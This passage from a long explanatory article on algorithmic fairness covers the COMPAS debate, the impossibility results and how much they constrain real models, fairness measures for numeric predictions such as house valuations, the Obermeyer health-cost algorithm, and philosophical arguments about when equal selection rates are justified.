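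Some critics objected that ProPublica's cutoff was too low and proposed flagging only scores above 7, but Chouldechova found that error rates were still substantially imbalanced at that cutoff. Chouldechova also distinguished predictive parity, meaning equal PPV at one cutoff, from calibration. A calibrated score can have unequal PPV if one group's flagged members mostly score just above the cutoff and the other's mostly score far above it.

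To show how unequal error rates can affect penalties, Chouldechova considered a rule that gives flagged defendants the maximum penalty and all others the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the races is the difference in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. With ProPublica's figures, if a flag added a year in jail, black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who would not have reoffended.

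*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had built its two-year dataset in a way that included too many people who had reoffended. Correcting the error lowers the overall rate of reoffending from 45.1% to 36.2%. It also changes the predictive values that Northpointe relied on, but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates that ProPublica cited.

### How much the theorems bind in practice

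The theorems rule out exact equality, which nobody expects of real data. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if a score comes very close to meeting their three conditions, then the predictions must be nearly perfect or the base rates nearly equal. But this result describes what happens as departures from the conditions shrink to zero, so it may not rule out gaps of five points, which a lender or regulator might accept.

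Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, counted the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV that are arithmetically possible for two groups, in steps of one percentage point. Raising the permitted gap between the groups from zero to ten points increased the number from 3,640 to 199,314. With a permitted gap of five points, many combinations remained as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points.

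They also derived a formula for the version of the problem that uses overall accuracy instead of PPV, and the results are even more encouraging. But accuracy never really conflicted with separation. If a model's false positive and false negative rates are equal to each other and the same in both groups, as in the loan model, its accuracy is also the same in both groups, whatever the base rates.

Suppose the lender in the loan example must also bring the two groups' PPVs within five points of each other. If it kept its error rates exactly equal across groups and still accepted 80% of good applicants, it would have to cut its false positive rate from 20% to about 2.6%. If the error rates could also differ by up to five points, it could accept 80% of good applicants and 10% of bad ones in group a, and 85% and 5% in group b, which would give PPVs of 92% and 88%. This still requires a much better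 model than the original one, and a bad applicant from group a would be twice as likely to get a loan as one from group b. Independence would still fail, since the lender would accept 52% of group a and 29% of group b.

Bell and colleagues then turned to five real datasets. For each task they looked for a set of people to select, 30% of them mistakes, that kept the gaps in all three rates within a tolerance. The last column gives the sizes of selection, as a share of everyone in the data, for which they found one:

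| Prediction | Groups | Base rates | Sizes that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default, Taiwan | Women, men | 21%, 24% | All |
| Mathematics exam, Ukraine | Urban, rural | 28%, 40% | 5% to 90% |
| Travel time, New York | Four racial groups | 49% to 69% | 5% to 55% |
| Diabetes, Bangladesh | Women, men | 90%, 45% | 5% to 10% |
| Ukrainian exam, Ukraine | Female, male | 4%, 11% | None |
| German exam, Ukraine | Urban, rural | 9%, 27% | None |

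A small gap in base rates does not guarantee that both criteria can be met. The rates for the Ukrainian exam differ by only six percentage points, but one is two and a half times the other. The positive results are also limited, because the search used the true outcomes to choose whom to select. They show that a suitable set of people exists, but a model that uses only the features might not be able to find it.

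*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) avoids the conflict in a different way. It requires the score to be calibrated by group, but requires equal error rates only for the decisions made from that score. The theorems don't rule this out, because each concerns a single prediction.

They proved that a set of decisions can come from a calibrated score with one common cutoff exactly when two conditions hold in every group. The share of accepted applicants who repay must be at least the cutoff, and the share of rejected applicants who would have repaid must be below it. For the loan decisions, every accepted applicant in group a can be scored 0.86 and every rejected one 0.27, while the scores in group b are 0.63 and 0.10. These scores are calibrated, and a lender that accepts everyone above 0.5 will make the original decisions, which satisfy separation.

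The scores still violate separation, as the theorems imply. Among people who would repay, the average score is 0.74 in group a and 0.52 in group b, so the arrangement depends on the cutoff. A more cautious lender with a cutoff of 0.7 would accept 80% of the applicants who would repay in group a and none in group b. If a default cost six times what a repaid loan earned, the lender would need an 86% chance of repayment to break even. Equal error rates would then be possible only if the true positive rate were at least 14 times the false positive rate, and in the loan model it is 4 times.

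Reich and Vijaykumar adjusted the COMPAS scores in this way, and removed the gaps in error rates between black and white defendants while keeping the scores calibrated. In a second test they used an American household survey to predict who would be able to pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills, and treated people with more and less education as the two groups. They required only equal true positive rates, with these results:

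| Method | True positive rate, more / less educated | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate score, all features | 79.5% / 66.1% | 0.517 |
| Calibrated score with equal true positive rates | 72.7% / 72.7% | 0.532 |
| Most accurate score, sensitive features left out | 60.3% / 51.8% | 0.591 |

Equalising the rates cost the lender a little and made loans harder to get for good applicants with more education. Requiring calibration as well did not add to the lender's loss. Leaving out the sensitive features was worse for the lender and for good applicants in both groups. However, equalising the rates requires knowing each person's group and changes some people's scores at random. It also leaves the predictive values unequal, so being flagged or accepted still implies a different probability of the outcome in each group.

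None of this work relaxes the conflict between independence and separation, which Matsui Smola and Smola measured directly. Let ε be the gap in acceptance rates between two groups, and let ρ be the larger of the gaps in their true and false positive rates. In each group:

|TPR − FPR| ≤ (ε + ρ) ÷ |p_a − p_b|

The left-hand side measures how well the decisions distinguish good applicants from bad ones. In the loan example it is 60 points and the base rates differ by 30, so the two gaps must add up to at least 18 points. If the lender capped each gap at five points, the left-hand side could be at most 33 points. If the base rates differed by only 10 points, the same caps would not limit the left-hand side.

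A lender can always narrow the gap in acceptance rates by discarding information. If it used the loan model for a random third of applicants and rejected everyone else, separation would still hold and the gap would fall from 18 points to 6. But the difference between the true and false positive rates would also fall, from 60 points to 20. Matsui Smola and Smola proved that no decisions satisfying separation can have a smaller gap for the same difference between these rates.

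They also tested how much accuracy is lost by requiring separation alone, using COMPAS and two income datasets, each randomly split ten times. In all 30 cases, decisions with exactly equal error rates across groups distinguished outcomes in the harder-to-predict group as well as any threshold on the score could. Only the easier-to-predict group lost accuracy.

By the same arithmetic, base rates alone explain little of the racial gap in how often COMPAS flagged defendants in ProPublica's data. COMPAS flagged 59% of black defendants and 35% of white defendants. Had black defendants faced the same error rates as white defendants, it would have flagged 38% of them. Satisfying separation at those error rates would therefore have violated independence by only about 3.5 points. Predictive values would have been unequal, however, since 70% of the flagged black defendants would have reoffended, compared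 with 59% of the flagged white defendants.

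## How do the criteria work when the prediction is a number?

For a yes-or-no decision, independence requires one rate to be equal across groups, and separation requires two. A house price or an insurance premium has no such rate. Comparing the share of each group above one threshold is not enough because, as with loan scores, groups can match at that threshold and differ at others. Suppose an insurer charges half of group a $450 and the other half $550, and charges half of group b $100 and the other half $900. In both groups, half the customers pay more than $500, and the average premium is $500. But half of group b pays more than $600, while nobody in group a does.

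Independence therefore has to hold for the whole distribution of predictions. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, state it as a condition on every threshold z and every group a:

P(R ≥ z | A = a) = P(R ≥ z)

The share of each group with a prediction of at least z must equal the share among everyone.

Separation imposes the same condition at each value y of the outcome:

P(R ≥ z | Y = y, A = a) = P(R ≥ z | Y = y)

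Among homes that sold for $300,000, for instance, valuations must have the same distribution in every neighbourhood. The same must be true at every other sale price.

### Two neighbourhoods

In this example, two neighbourhoods, a and b, have equal numbers of homes. All amounts are in thousands of dollars. Sale prices are normally distributed, with a mean of 400 in a and 250 in b and a standard deviation of 75 in both. A valuation model receives one signal about each home, equal to its sale price plus random noise with a standard deviation of 37.5.

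A home with an unusually high signal probably has a high price, but its noise is probably positive too. The most accurate estimate therefore lies between the signal and the mean, an adjustment statisticians call shrinkage. The size of the adjustment depends on the signal's reliability, which is the share of its variance that comes from real differences in price. Within each neighbourhood, the reliability is 75² ÷ (75² + 37.5²), or 0.8.

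Three models use the signal differently:

- **Model 1** takes the neighbourhood into account: value = neighbourhood mean + 0.8 × (signal − neighbourhood mean).
- **Model 2** ignores the neighbourhood: value = 325 + 0.889 × (signal − 325). The mean of all homes is 325, and the reliability is higher because prices vary more across both neighbourhoods than within one.
- **Model 3** enforces independence by centring both neighbourhoods on 325: value = 325 + 0.8 × (signal − neighbourhood mean).

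| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value in a (average price 400) | 400 | 391.7 | 325 |
| Average value in b (average price 250) | 250 | 258.3 | 325 |
| Average value of homes that sold for 300, in a | 320 | 302.8 | 245 |
| Average value of homes that sold for 300, in b | 290 | 302.8 | 365 |
| Average price of homes valued at 300, in a | 300 | 317.5 | 375 |
| Average price of homes valued at 300, in b | 300 | 287.5 | 225 |
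| Typical error (root mean square) | 33.5 | 35.4 | 82.2 |
| Criterion satisfied | Sufficiency | Separation | Independence |

Model 1 is the most accurate, and it is calibrated by group. But among homes that sold for 300, its valuations average 30 higher in group a than in group b. Model 2 has no such gap and is only slightly less accurate, but it overvalues homes in group b by 8.3 on average and undervalues homes in group a by the same amount.

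Model 3's average valuation is off by 75 in each neighbourhood. Any model that satisfies independence must give both neighbourhoods the same average valuation. Since their average prices are 400 and 250, the two errors must add up to at least 150. Model 3 also violates separation by much more than Model 1 does, and in the opposite direction. Of two homes that sold for the same price, it values the one in neighbourhood a at 120 less.

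### How shrinkage produces the conflict

The 30-point gap in Model 1 follows from a short calculation. Write λ for the reliability and μ for a neighbourhood's mean price. Noise averages out to zero among homes that sold for the same price, y, so their average valuation is:

μ + λ(y − μ) = λy + (1 − λ)μ

Model 1 thus mixes evidence about the home itself with the average of its neighbourhood. The first term is the same in both neighbourhoods. Subtracting one neighbourhood's average from the other's leaves:

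gap = (1 − λ)(μ_a − μ_b) = 0.2 × 150 = 30

The gap is the same at every price. It disappears only if the signal is perfect (λ = 1) or the neighbourhoods have equal means. These conditions correspond to the two cases in which separation and sufficiency can both hold for yes-or-no outcomes. Halving the noise in the signal would raise the reliability to 0.94 and cut the gap to about 9.

Although Model 2 leaves out the neighbourhood, homes with the same valuation still sell for 30 more in a than in b, whatever the valuation. A buyer who relied on Model 2 would therefore tend to overpay in b. Under Model 1, an owner in b gets a lower valuation than the owner of an equally expensive home in a.

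*Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification* (Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan, 2020) reports a similar pattern in real data, using a linear model to predict violent crime in 1,994 American communities. With little or no fairness constraint, the model nearly satisfied sufficiency. But among communities with the same recorded crime rate, it predicted more crime in those where most residents were black.

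Independence and separation also conflict here. If separation holds, homes that sold for y have the same average valuation, m(y), in both neighbourhoods. Each neighbourhood's average valuation is the average of m(y) over its own prices. For any given price, a larger share of homes sold above it in a than in b. So if m(y) rises with the price, the average valuation must be higher in a, and independence fails. Both criteria could hold only if differences in price cancelled out, as the differences in repayment did in the three-valued loan example. Under Model 2, the average valuations differ by 0.889 × 150, or 133.

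Separation was easy to achieve here because the signal depends only on the price and on noise that is the same in both neighbourhoods. Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, proved that a model satisfies separation whenever it uses only features that are independent of the group among cases with the same outcome. Features such as floor area often don't meet this condition, since 300 may buy a larger house in b than in a. Tang and Zhang also studied a linear case in which the group influences a feature and the feature influences the outcome. They proved that no linear model that uses the feature can satisfy separation unless both noise terms are normally distributed. Randomising the predictions makes separation possible under mild conditions.

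Unequal data quality can also break separation. Suppose the noise in b had a standard deviation of 75 instead of 37.5, and Model 2 kept the same formula. Homes that sold for 300 would still have an average valuation of 302.8 in both neighbourhoods. But their valuations would have a standard deviation of 33 in a and 67 in b, so owners in b would face much larger errors in both directions.

### Measuring departures from independence

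Real predictions for different groups will never match exactly, so an auditor needs to measure how far apart they are. The next table applies several measures to the three models. The last two rows compare only homes that sold for the same price, so they concern separation.

| Measure | Value for no disparity | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap in the share of homes valued above a threshold | 0 | 74 points | 63 points | 0 |
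| Difference between average valuations | 0 | 150 | 133 | 0 |
| Chance that a random home in a has a higher valuation than one in b | 50% | 94% | 90% | 50% |
| Largest gap in shares, at the same price | 0 | 38 points | 0 | 95 points |
| Average density ratio, at the same price | 1 | 1.86 | 1 | 4.4 million |

Independence requires predictions to have the same distribution in each group. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance measures departures from this as the largest gap between the groups' cumulative distributions, which is the gap at the threshold where the shares of each group above it differ most. Under Model 1 that threshold is 325, and 87% of homes in a are valued above it, compared with 13% in b, a gap of 74 percentage points. For sale prices, the largest gap is 68 points. Model 1 widens the gap because shrinkage reduces the spread of valuations within each neighbourhood but leaves the averages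 150 apart.

Papers define this measure in slightly different ways. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (2026) compares two groups with each other, which gives 74 points for Model 1. Agarwal and colleagues compare each group with everyone, which gives 37.

The distance shows how many people a disparity affects at the worst threshold, but not how much money is involved. If everyone in one group paid $500 and everyone in another paid $501, the distance would be 100 points, the maximum. The Wasserstein distance, which *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists among the alternatives, is the average amount by which one group's predictions would have to change to match the other's distribution. In this example, it would be $1.

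**Gaps between means** are also in dollars and are easier to explain. *Generalized Disparate Impact for Configurable Fairness Solutions in ML* (Giuliani, Misino and Lombardi, 2023) describes an index that adds up the distances between each group's average and the overall average. For Model 1 this is $75 + $75, or $150. The paper extends the idea to group membership that is a matter of degree, such as the percentage of a neighbourhood's residents who belong to a minority. The simplest version is the slope of a straight line fitted to the predictions, ignoring its sign. But any measure based on means is zero for the insurer that charges one group $450 or $550 and the other $100 or $900, because the two groups' averages are equal.

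**Maximal correlation** can detect such differences. The ordinary correlation between group and premium is zero in the insurance example, because the averages are equal. Maximal correlation is the highest correlation obtainable after transforming each variable by any function:

HGR(A, R) = max over f and g of corr(f(A), g(R))

HGR stands for Hirschfeld, Gebelein and Rényi, and the maximum is strictly a supremum. The HGR coefficient runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only if the variables are independent. In the insurance example, each premium can be replaced with its distance from $500, which is always $50 in group a and $400 in group b. The correlation is therefore 1, because the premium determines the group.

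*Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments* (Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui, 2019) proposed maximal correlation as a fairness measure because it doesn't require sorting people into discrete groups. However, Giuliani and colleagues pointed out that it doesn't depend on scale. If the insurer moved every premium 99% of the way towards $500, group a would pay $499.50 or $500.50 and group b would pay $496 or $504, but the maximal correlation would still be 1.

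A more serious problem is that allowing any function leads to overfitting. If every neighbourhood in a sample has a different percentage of minority residents, some function will map each percentage to exactly the prediction made there. The sample correlation is then 1 even if the percentages and predictions are unrelated. *Robust Non-Linear Correlations via Polynomial Regression* (Giuliani and Lombardi, 2025) addressed this by allowing only polynomials of a chosen degree. In three datasets, degrees above about three added little. Some other methods use random steps, so two audits of the same model can give different results.

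### Guessing the group from the prediction

Steinberg and colleagues proposed measuring all three criteria by how well a second model can guess the group. For separation, the quantity of interest is a density ratio:

P(R | Y, A = a) ÷ P(R | Y, A = b)

Separation holds if, among cases with the same outcome, the density of each prediction in one group divided by its density in the other is always 1. Estimating the two densities directly is hard, but Bayes' rule allows the ratio to be calculated from two classifiers instead. One estimates the probability that a case belongs to the first group from the outcome alone, and the other estimates it from the outcome and the prediction together. The ratio is the second classifier's odds divided by the first's.

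For example, 34% of the homes that sold for 300 are in neighbourhood a. Among those that Model 1 also valued at 320, the share is 46%. The odds of being in neighbourhood a rise from 0.51 to 0.85, so the ratio at this point is 1.65. Under Model 2, the share would stay at 34% whatever the valuation, and the ratio would be 1. For independence, one classifier guesses the group from the prediction, and its output is compared with the groups' overall shares.

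Averaging the ratio over all cases gives a single, unstable number. For Model 3 the true average is about 4.4 million, and nearly all of that comes from valuations so improbable that a real sample would not contain them. Steinberg and colleagues acknowledged that one case can dominate the estimate. In their crime data, they also found that the average could make a clearly unfair model look fair if it was equally unfair to both groups.

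They preferred a measure based on mutual information. For independence, they divided the mutual information between group and prediction by the entropy of the group, so that 0 means no disparity and 1 means that the group can be determined exactly from the prediction. For separation, they used the additional information that the prediction gives about the group once the outcome is known. The measure was 0.32 in a simulation where the groups' predictions had different variances, a difference that comparing averages can miss. It requires discrete groups, though *FairReweighing* (2025) extends it to continuous ones.

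*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* also trains a classifier to guess the group, but measures its success by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a random member of one group a higher score than a random member of the other. A value of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance.

### Comparing pairs

Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues (2019), in *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression*, avoided densities by comparing predictions two at a time. Their version of independence requires that when one person is drawn at random from each group, either is equally likely to have the higher prediction. This is weaker than full independence, and the insurer satisfies it because a random customer from group a pays more than one from group b exactly half the time.

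Pairwise equal opportunity, a counterpart of separation, compares how often the model puts two cases in the right order. For pairs with one home in group a and one in group b, the model should order them correctly as often when the home in a sold for more as when the home in b did. The strict version also requires the same accuracy for pairs within a single group.

In *Comparative Separation*, Xi, Capak and colleagues (2026) adopted the strict version for data that contain only comparisons. People often find it easier to say which of two things is better than to score each one, so an auditor might have reliable comparisons but no reliable outcomes. For yes-or-no outcomes and decisions, Xi and colleagues proved that comparative separation is equivalent to ordinary separation. Testing it takes about twice as many pairs as the ordinary test takes individual cases, because half of all pairs are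 ties when the two outcomes are equally common.

They left open whether separation and comparative separation are equivalent for numerical outcomes. In an experiment on 284 software tasks, they adjusted a model that estimated how much effort each task needed. The mutual-information measure of separation fell from 0.011 to 0.006, but the share of tests that found a violation of comparative separation fell only from 33% to 31%. They suggested that the original model might have had little bias to remove, or that the two criteria might differ when the outcome is a number.

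The two neighbourhoods show that the criteria do differ. Model 2 satisfies separation exactly, yet its accuracy depends on which neighbourhood has the dearer home:

| Pairs | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both homes in the same neighbourhood | 85% | 85% |
| One in each, home in a sold for more | 98% | 95% |
| One in each, home in b sold for more | 54% | 76% |

The last two rows differ because some pairs are harder to order than others. Prices differ by 167 on average when the home in a is worth more, but by only 48 when the home in b is worth more, so noise reverses the order more often in the second case. This can't happen with yes-or-no outcomes, because every pair that differs does so by the same amount. To equalise the two rows by shifting valuations, a model would have to value homes in b above equally priced homes in a, which would violate separation. The pairwise test is still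 informative about Model 1, which does little better than a coin toss when the home in b is worth more. But for prices, failing the test is not evidence that a model violates separation.

### Why separation is hard to test

Hardly any two homes sell for exactly the same price, so an auditor has to compare homes within a price band. Among homes that sold for between 250 and 350, the average price is 313 in a and 293 in b. Model 2 would therefore value those in a at 18 more on average, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that it violates separation. Narrowing the band to between 290 and 310 reduces this spurious gap to less than 1, but the band then contains only 4% of the homes in a, down from 23%.

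*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that no test can avoid this problem without further assumptions. If the variable held fixed is continuous, a test that raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time, whatever the data are like, can't detect any real violation more than 5% of the time. An auditor therefore has to make an assumption, such as that average valuations change smoothly with price.

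Shah and Peters proposed a test of this kind. Applied to valuations, it would predict both the valuation and the neighbourhood from the sale price, then check whether the two prediction errors are correlated. Under Model 1 they would be, because homes in neighbourhood a have higher valuations than we would predict from their prices alone.

**Small groups** make disparities look larger than they are. Most measures can't fall below zero, so random errors push them up instead of cancelling out. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) demonstrates this upward bias in several common measures of group differences. Suppose valuations have the same distribution in two neighbourhoods, with a standard deviation of 75. In samples of 20 homes from each, the averages typically differ by about 19, and the largest gap between the cumulative distributions is about 25 percentage points. With 2,000 homes from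 each, these figures fall to about 2 and 3 percentage points.

The size of the smaller group usually limits precision. The data in *Machine Learning Fairness in House Price Prediction* (Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad, 2025) covered 232,057 homes in San Antonio, but only 5,893 were outside white-majority areas. Dividing such a group into price bands leaves few homes in each, and testing every band raises the chance of a false alarm. An auditor who ran 20 independent tests at the 5% level would have a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent violation, even if separation held in every band.

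Different measures of the same criterion can also disagree about which model is fairer. In *On the Consistency of Fairness Measurement Methods for Regression Tasks*, Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2024) trained 22 models on each of three datasets and ranked them by several measures. Two measures of independence based on cumulative distributions produced nearly the same rankings, with correlations of at least 0.90. For separation, the rankings from the density ratio and from a measure based on maximal correlation had a correlation of 0.86 for law students' grades, 0.64 for crime rates and −0.17 for insurance costs, where the two rankings were nearly unrelated.

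Part of the problem is the choice of classifier. A follow-up paper, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement* (Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad, 2025), kept the density-ratio method but changed the classifier that predicts the group. Three similar linear classifiers gave nearly identical rankings. When a more flexible classifier replaced one of them, the rankings for independence correlated with the originals at only 0.15, −0.35 and 0.13 in the three datasets. In simulated data, the disagreement grew as the groups moved further apart, so the method is least dependable when the disparity is large. This happened partly because the predicted probabilities of group membership came close to 0 or 1, which made the ratios extreme.

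## When is independence the right demand?

Independence does not depend on outcomes, so a lender that follows it must accept two groups at the same rate even if its records show that one group repays twice as often. Anyone who demands independence therefore needs a reason to set the recorded difference aside. The reason could be that the difference comes from bad measurement, that it is real but results from injustice, or that it has no bearing on who should get the benefit.

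### Groups that are alike but look different

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguished the quality a decision should depend on, which they called the construct, from the records used to measure it. A college may want students who persevere, but it sees only their answers to a survey about perseverance. Since nobody can observe the construct directly, the choice of a fairness criterion depends on what one assumes about it.

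They described two such assumptions, or worldviews. Under "what you see is what you get", the records are nearly accurate, so a gap between groups in the records reflects a real gap. Under "we're all equal", the groups are nearly identical in the construct, so a large gap in the records must come from distorted measurement. The second worldview leads to this argument for independence:

1. The groups do not differ in the quality that the decision should depend on.
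2. Only a difference in that quality could justify a difference in acceptance rates.
3. Therefore, the acceptance rates should be equal.

*Discriminative but Not Discriminatory* (Yeom and Tschantz, 2018) makes the argument precise by defining a model as amplifying disparity if the gap between groups is larger in its predictions than in the construct. If the groups are alike in the construct, the permitted gap is zero, and only independence avoids amplification. If the records are accurate, separation is enough to avoid it. Two people who agree about what discrimination is can therefore choose different criteria because one trusts the data and the other doesn't.

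The argument is valid, but it supports independence only if the groups really are alike. Outside evidence can support this assumption without proving it. Friedler and colleagues cite research that found that SAT verbal questions worked differently for African American students, and that cast doubt on the scores as a measure of their ability. But a flawed test may exaggerate a real difference between groups rather than create a false one. In that case, equal acceptance rates are unfair to the group that performs better, because some of its members are rejected while less able members of the other group are accepted.

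Yeom and Tschantz therefore proposed a compromise for cases where part of the gap is real. If α is the real share of the recorded gap in outcomes, the gap in acceptance rates may be at most α times the recorded gap. In the loan example, base rates differ by 30 percentage points and acceptance rates by 18, so the lender passes if at least 60% of the recorded gap is real. If only a third of the recorded gap were real, the limit would be 10 points. Setting α to zero gives independence. The value of α cannot be determined from the data, but it is possible to calculate how a wrong value would affect accuracy. For example, if the 30-point gap were entirely real, decisions that satisfied independence could be right for at most 85% of people, averaged over the two groups.

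Even when the groups are alike, selecting at equal rates may pick the wrong people. If a test understates the ability of everyone in group b by ten points, taking the top fifth of each group still selects the same people as an accurate test would. But if the test understates ability by 20 points only for the half of group b that went to poor schools, taking the top fifth of group b will select mostly people from the other half, and independence will still hold.

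### Health spending as a record of health need

Distorted records do not always call for independence, as a case from American medicine shows. Health systems use algorithms to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex conditions extra nursing and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used algorithm using data on 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for enrolment and asked doctors to consider others above the 55th percentile.

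The algorithm did not use race. Its developers had trained it to predict a patient's medical costs in the following year, since sicker people generally cost more to treat. Its predictions were about equally accurate for black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059.

But costs were a distorted measure of illness, because black patients generated $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues pointed to other possible causes, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of black patients. Because of the gap in costs, black patients at the threshold for automatic enrolment had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients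 with the same score.

To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The black share of those above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three new models, which differed only in the outcome they predicted:

| Outcome predicted | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs in top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in top 3% |
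|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Costs of emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Independence would have made the original problem worse. Black patients were about 12% of the sample, so equal selection rates would have cut their share of the automatic places from 17.7% to about 12%. An auditor who looked only at selection rates might have concluded that the algorithm favoured them. But black patients had greater actual need, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions compared with 1.2 among white patients, and the cost records reflected only part of that difference.

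The better remedy was to change what the algorithm predicted. Its manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer then tried an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

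New York's financial and health regulators responded quickly. In October 2019 they told UnitedHealth Group to show that its product Impact Pro, the algorithm in the study, was not discriminatory or stop using it, Government Technology reported. A 2024 federal rule, reproduced in AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, bans discrimination through such tools. It also requires health providers to look for tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. The algorithm in the study left out race but used age and sex, so the ban and these duties would both apply to a tool like it. A court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity in October 2025, but the rest remains in force, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

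Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) later tested another fix in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, using a synthetic version of the hospital data. They kept future cost as the outcome but removed past costs and demographic facts from the model's inputs, leaving 128 of the original 150. At every programme size they tested, using the smaller model enrolled more patients with high needs and more black patients. Past spending helped to predict future spending, but among patients with the same current health it was a poor guide to future illness.

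Sometimes including group membership in a model helps. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024) examined a risk score for which black participants' family medical histories were less complete. It found that adding race to the model raised black participants' share of the higher-risk half from 66.1% to 74.4%.

A new outcome may also be flawed. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* (2025) raises the concern that doctors may underdiagnose illness in minority groups, in which case counting diagnoses would also understate need. Obermeyer and colleagues partly guarded against this by checking laboratory results and blood pressure, which also showed that black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Where such checks are possible, correcting the recorded outcome is better than equalising decision rates across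 groups. Independence is more useful when there is good reason to think the groups are alike and the record cannot be corrected.

### Real differences with unjust causes

Friedler and colleagues allowed a second reading of "we're all equal": that groups may differ, but a decision-maker should treat them as if they did not. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, argued that this second reading needs a separate defence. They distinguished the potential people are born with from the abilities they later develop, and called the influences in between "life's bias".

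An example from lending, which they take from the philosopher Reuben Binns, shows the difference. Suppose women have worse repayment records than men. Lenders may have given men more time to pay, in which case the records are misleading. Or women may be more likely to be single parents, in which case they really do find it harder to repay. A defender of independence can accept the second explanation and argue as follows:

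1. The groups had the same potential at birth.
2. Injustice has since made their abilities or circumstances unequal.
3. People should not lose opportunities because of injustice for which they are not responsible.
4. Therefore, the acceptance rates should be equal.

This argument depends on a theory of justice as well as facts. Luck egalitarians hold that any inequality people are not responsible for is unjust, at least if institutions could prevent or redress it. John Rawls accepted some inequalities that arise from natural talent, provided they are not shaped by class background and benefit the worst-off. Others think it is not unjust for parents to read bedtime stories to their children, even if the habit is more common in some cultures and gives those children an advantage. Two people could agree about every cause of a gap in exam results and still disagree about whether a college should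 offset it.

Hertweck and colleagues then showed that equal potential and later injustice are not enough to justify requiring independence. In their counterexample, two groups of children are equally prone to a painful disorder that shortens life. Discrimination has left mothers in one group living near polluting factories, so more of their children develop the disorder. A treatment during pregnancy cures it but causes monthly migraines, and a perfect predictor identifies who needs the treatment.

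The predictor selects more children from the polluted neighbourhoods, which violates independence. But equalising the rates would mean leaving a sick child untreated or treating a healthy one and causing migraines. Nobody has reason to prefer that, so the injustice behind the disorder does not justify equalising treatment rates.

Only sick children benefit from the treatment, while nearly every applicant wants a job or a loan. That difference might make the case unusual, but Hertweck and colleagues answered that many goods have mixed effects. A student may suffer at a university that is too demanding, and a prisoner who reoffends on parole may return to prison with a worse record. The argument from injustice therefore works only if acceptance will benefit the people who gain it.

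Hertweck and colleagues also used a second counterexample to argue that independence can be the right demand even without injustice. After a flood, rescuers use a model to decide where to send drones. One group lives mostly in a dense city and the other in the suburbs, because of harmless preferences about neighbours. Sending the drones wherever they will save the most lives might make a city resident ten times as likely to survive as a suburban one. Hertweck and colleagues argued that everyone has an equal claim to rescue, so the groups should have equal chances of being rescued. They considered this case less conclusive than their first, and accepted a compromise between equal chances and the number of lives saved.

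In the flood example, everyone needs rescue, so if need is the outcome, equal rescue rates satisfy both independence and separation. The example therefore doesn't support equalising rates between groups whose needs differ.

### Goods to which every group has a proportional claim

Some goods resemble rescue in that people's claims to them do not depend on how well they would perform. The argument for sharing these in proportion does not rely on past injustice or distorted records:

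1. The good exists to include people, not to reward them or to act on a prediction about them.
2. Members of every group have an equal claim to inclusion.
3. Therefore, the good should reach every group at the same rate.

Independence is plausibly the right demand when the outcome is hearing about a vacancy, appearing in search results or sitting on a citizens' panel. Friedler and colleagues describe a college that sees itself as a social equaliser and admits applicants from all class backgrounds at about the same rate. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) considers visibility on music platforms and proposes ways for users to coordinate so that recommendations become more equitable for emerging artists.

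But independence makes each group's share of acceptances proportional to its share of the people the model assesses, which may differ from its share of the population. Suppose a city wants a panel of 100 residents. Its two groups are equal in size, but 700 volunteers come from group a and 300 from group b. Equal acceptance rates give a panel of 70 and 30. A panel that mirrors the city needs 50 from each group, so the city would have to violate independence by accepting about 7% of volunteers from group a and 17% from group b.

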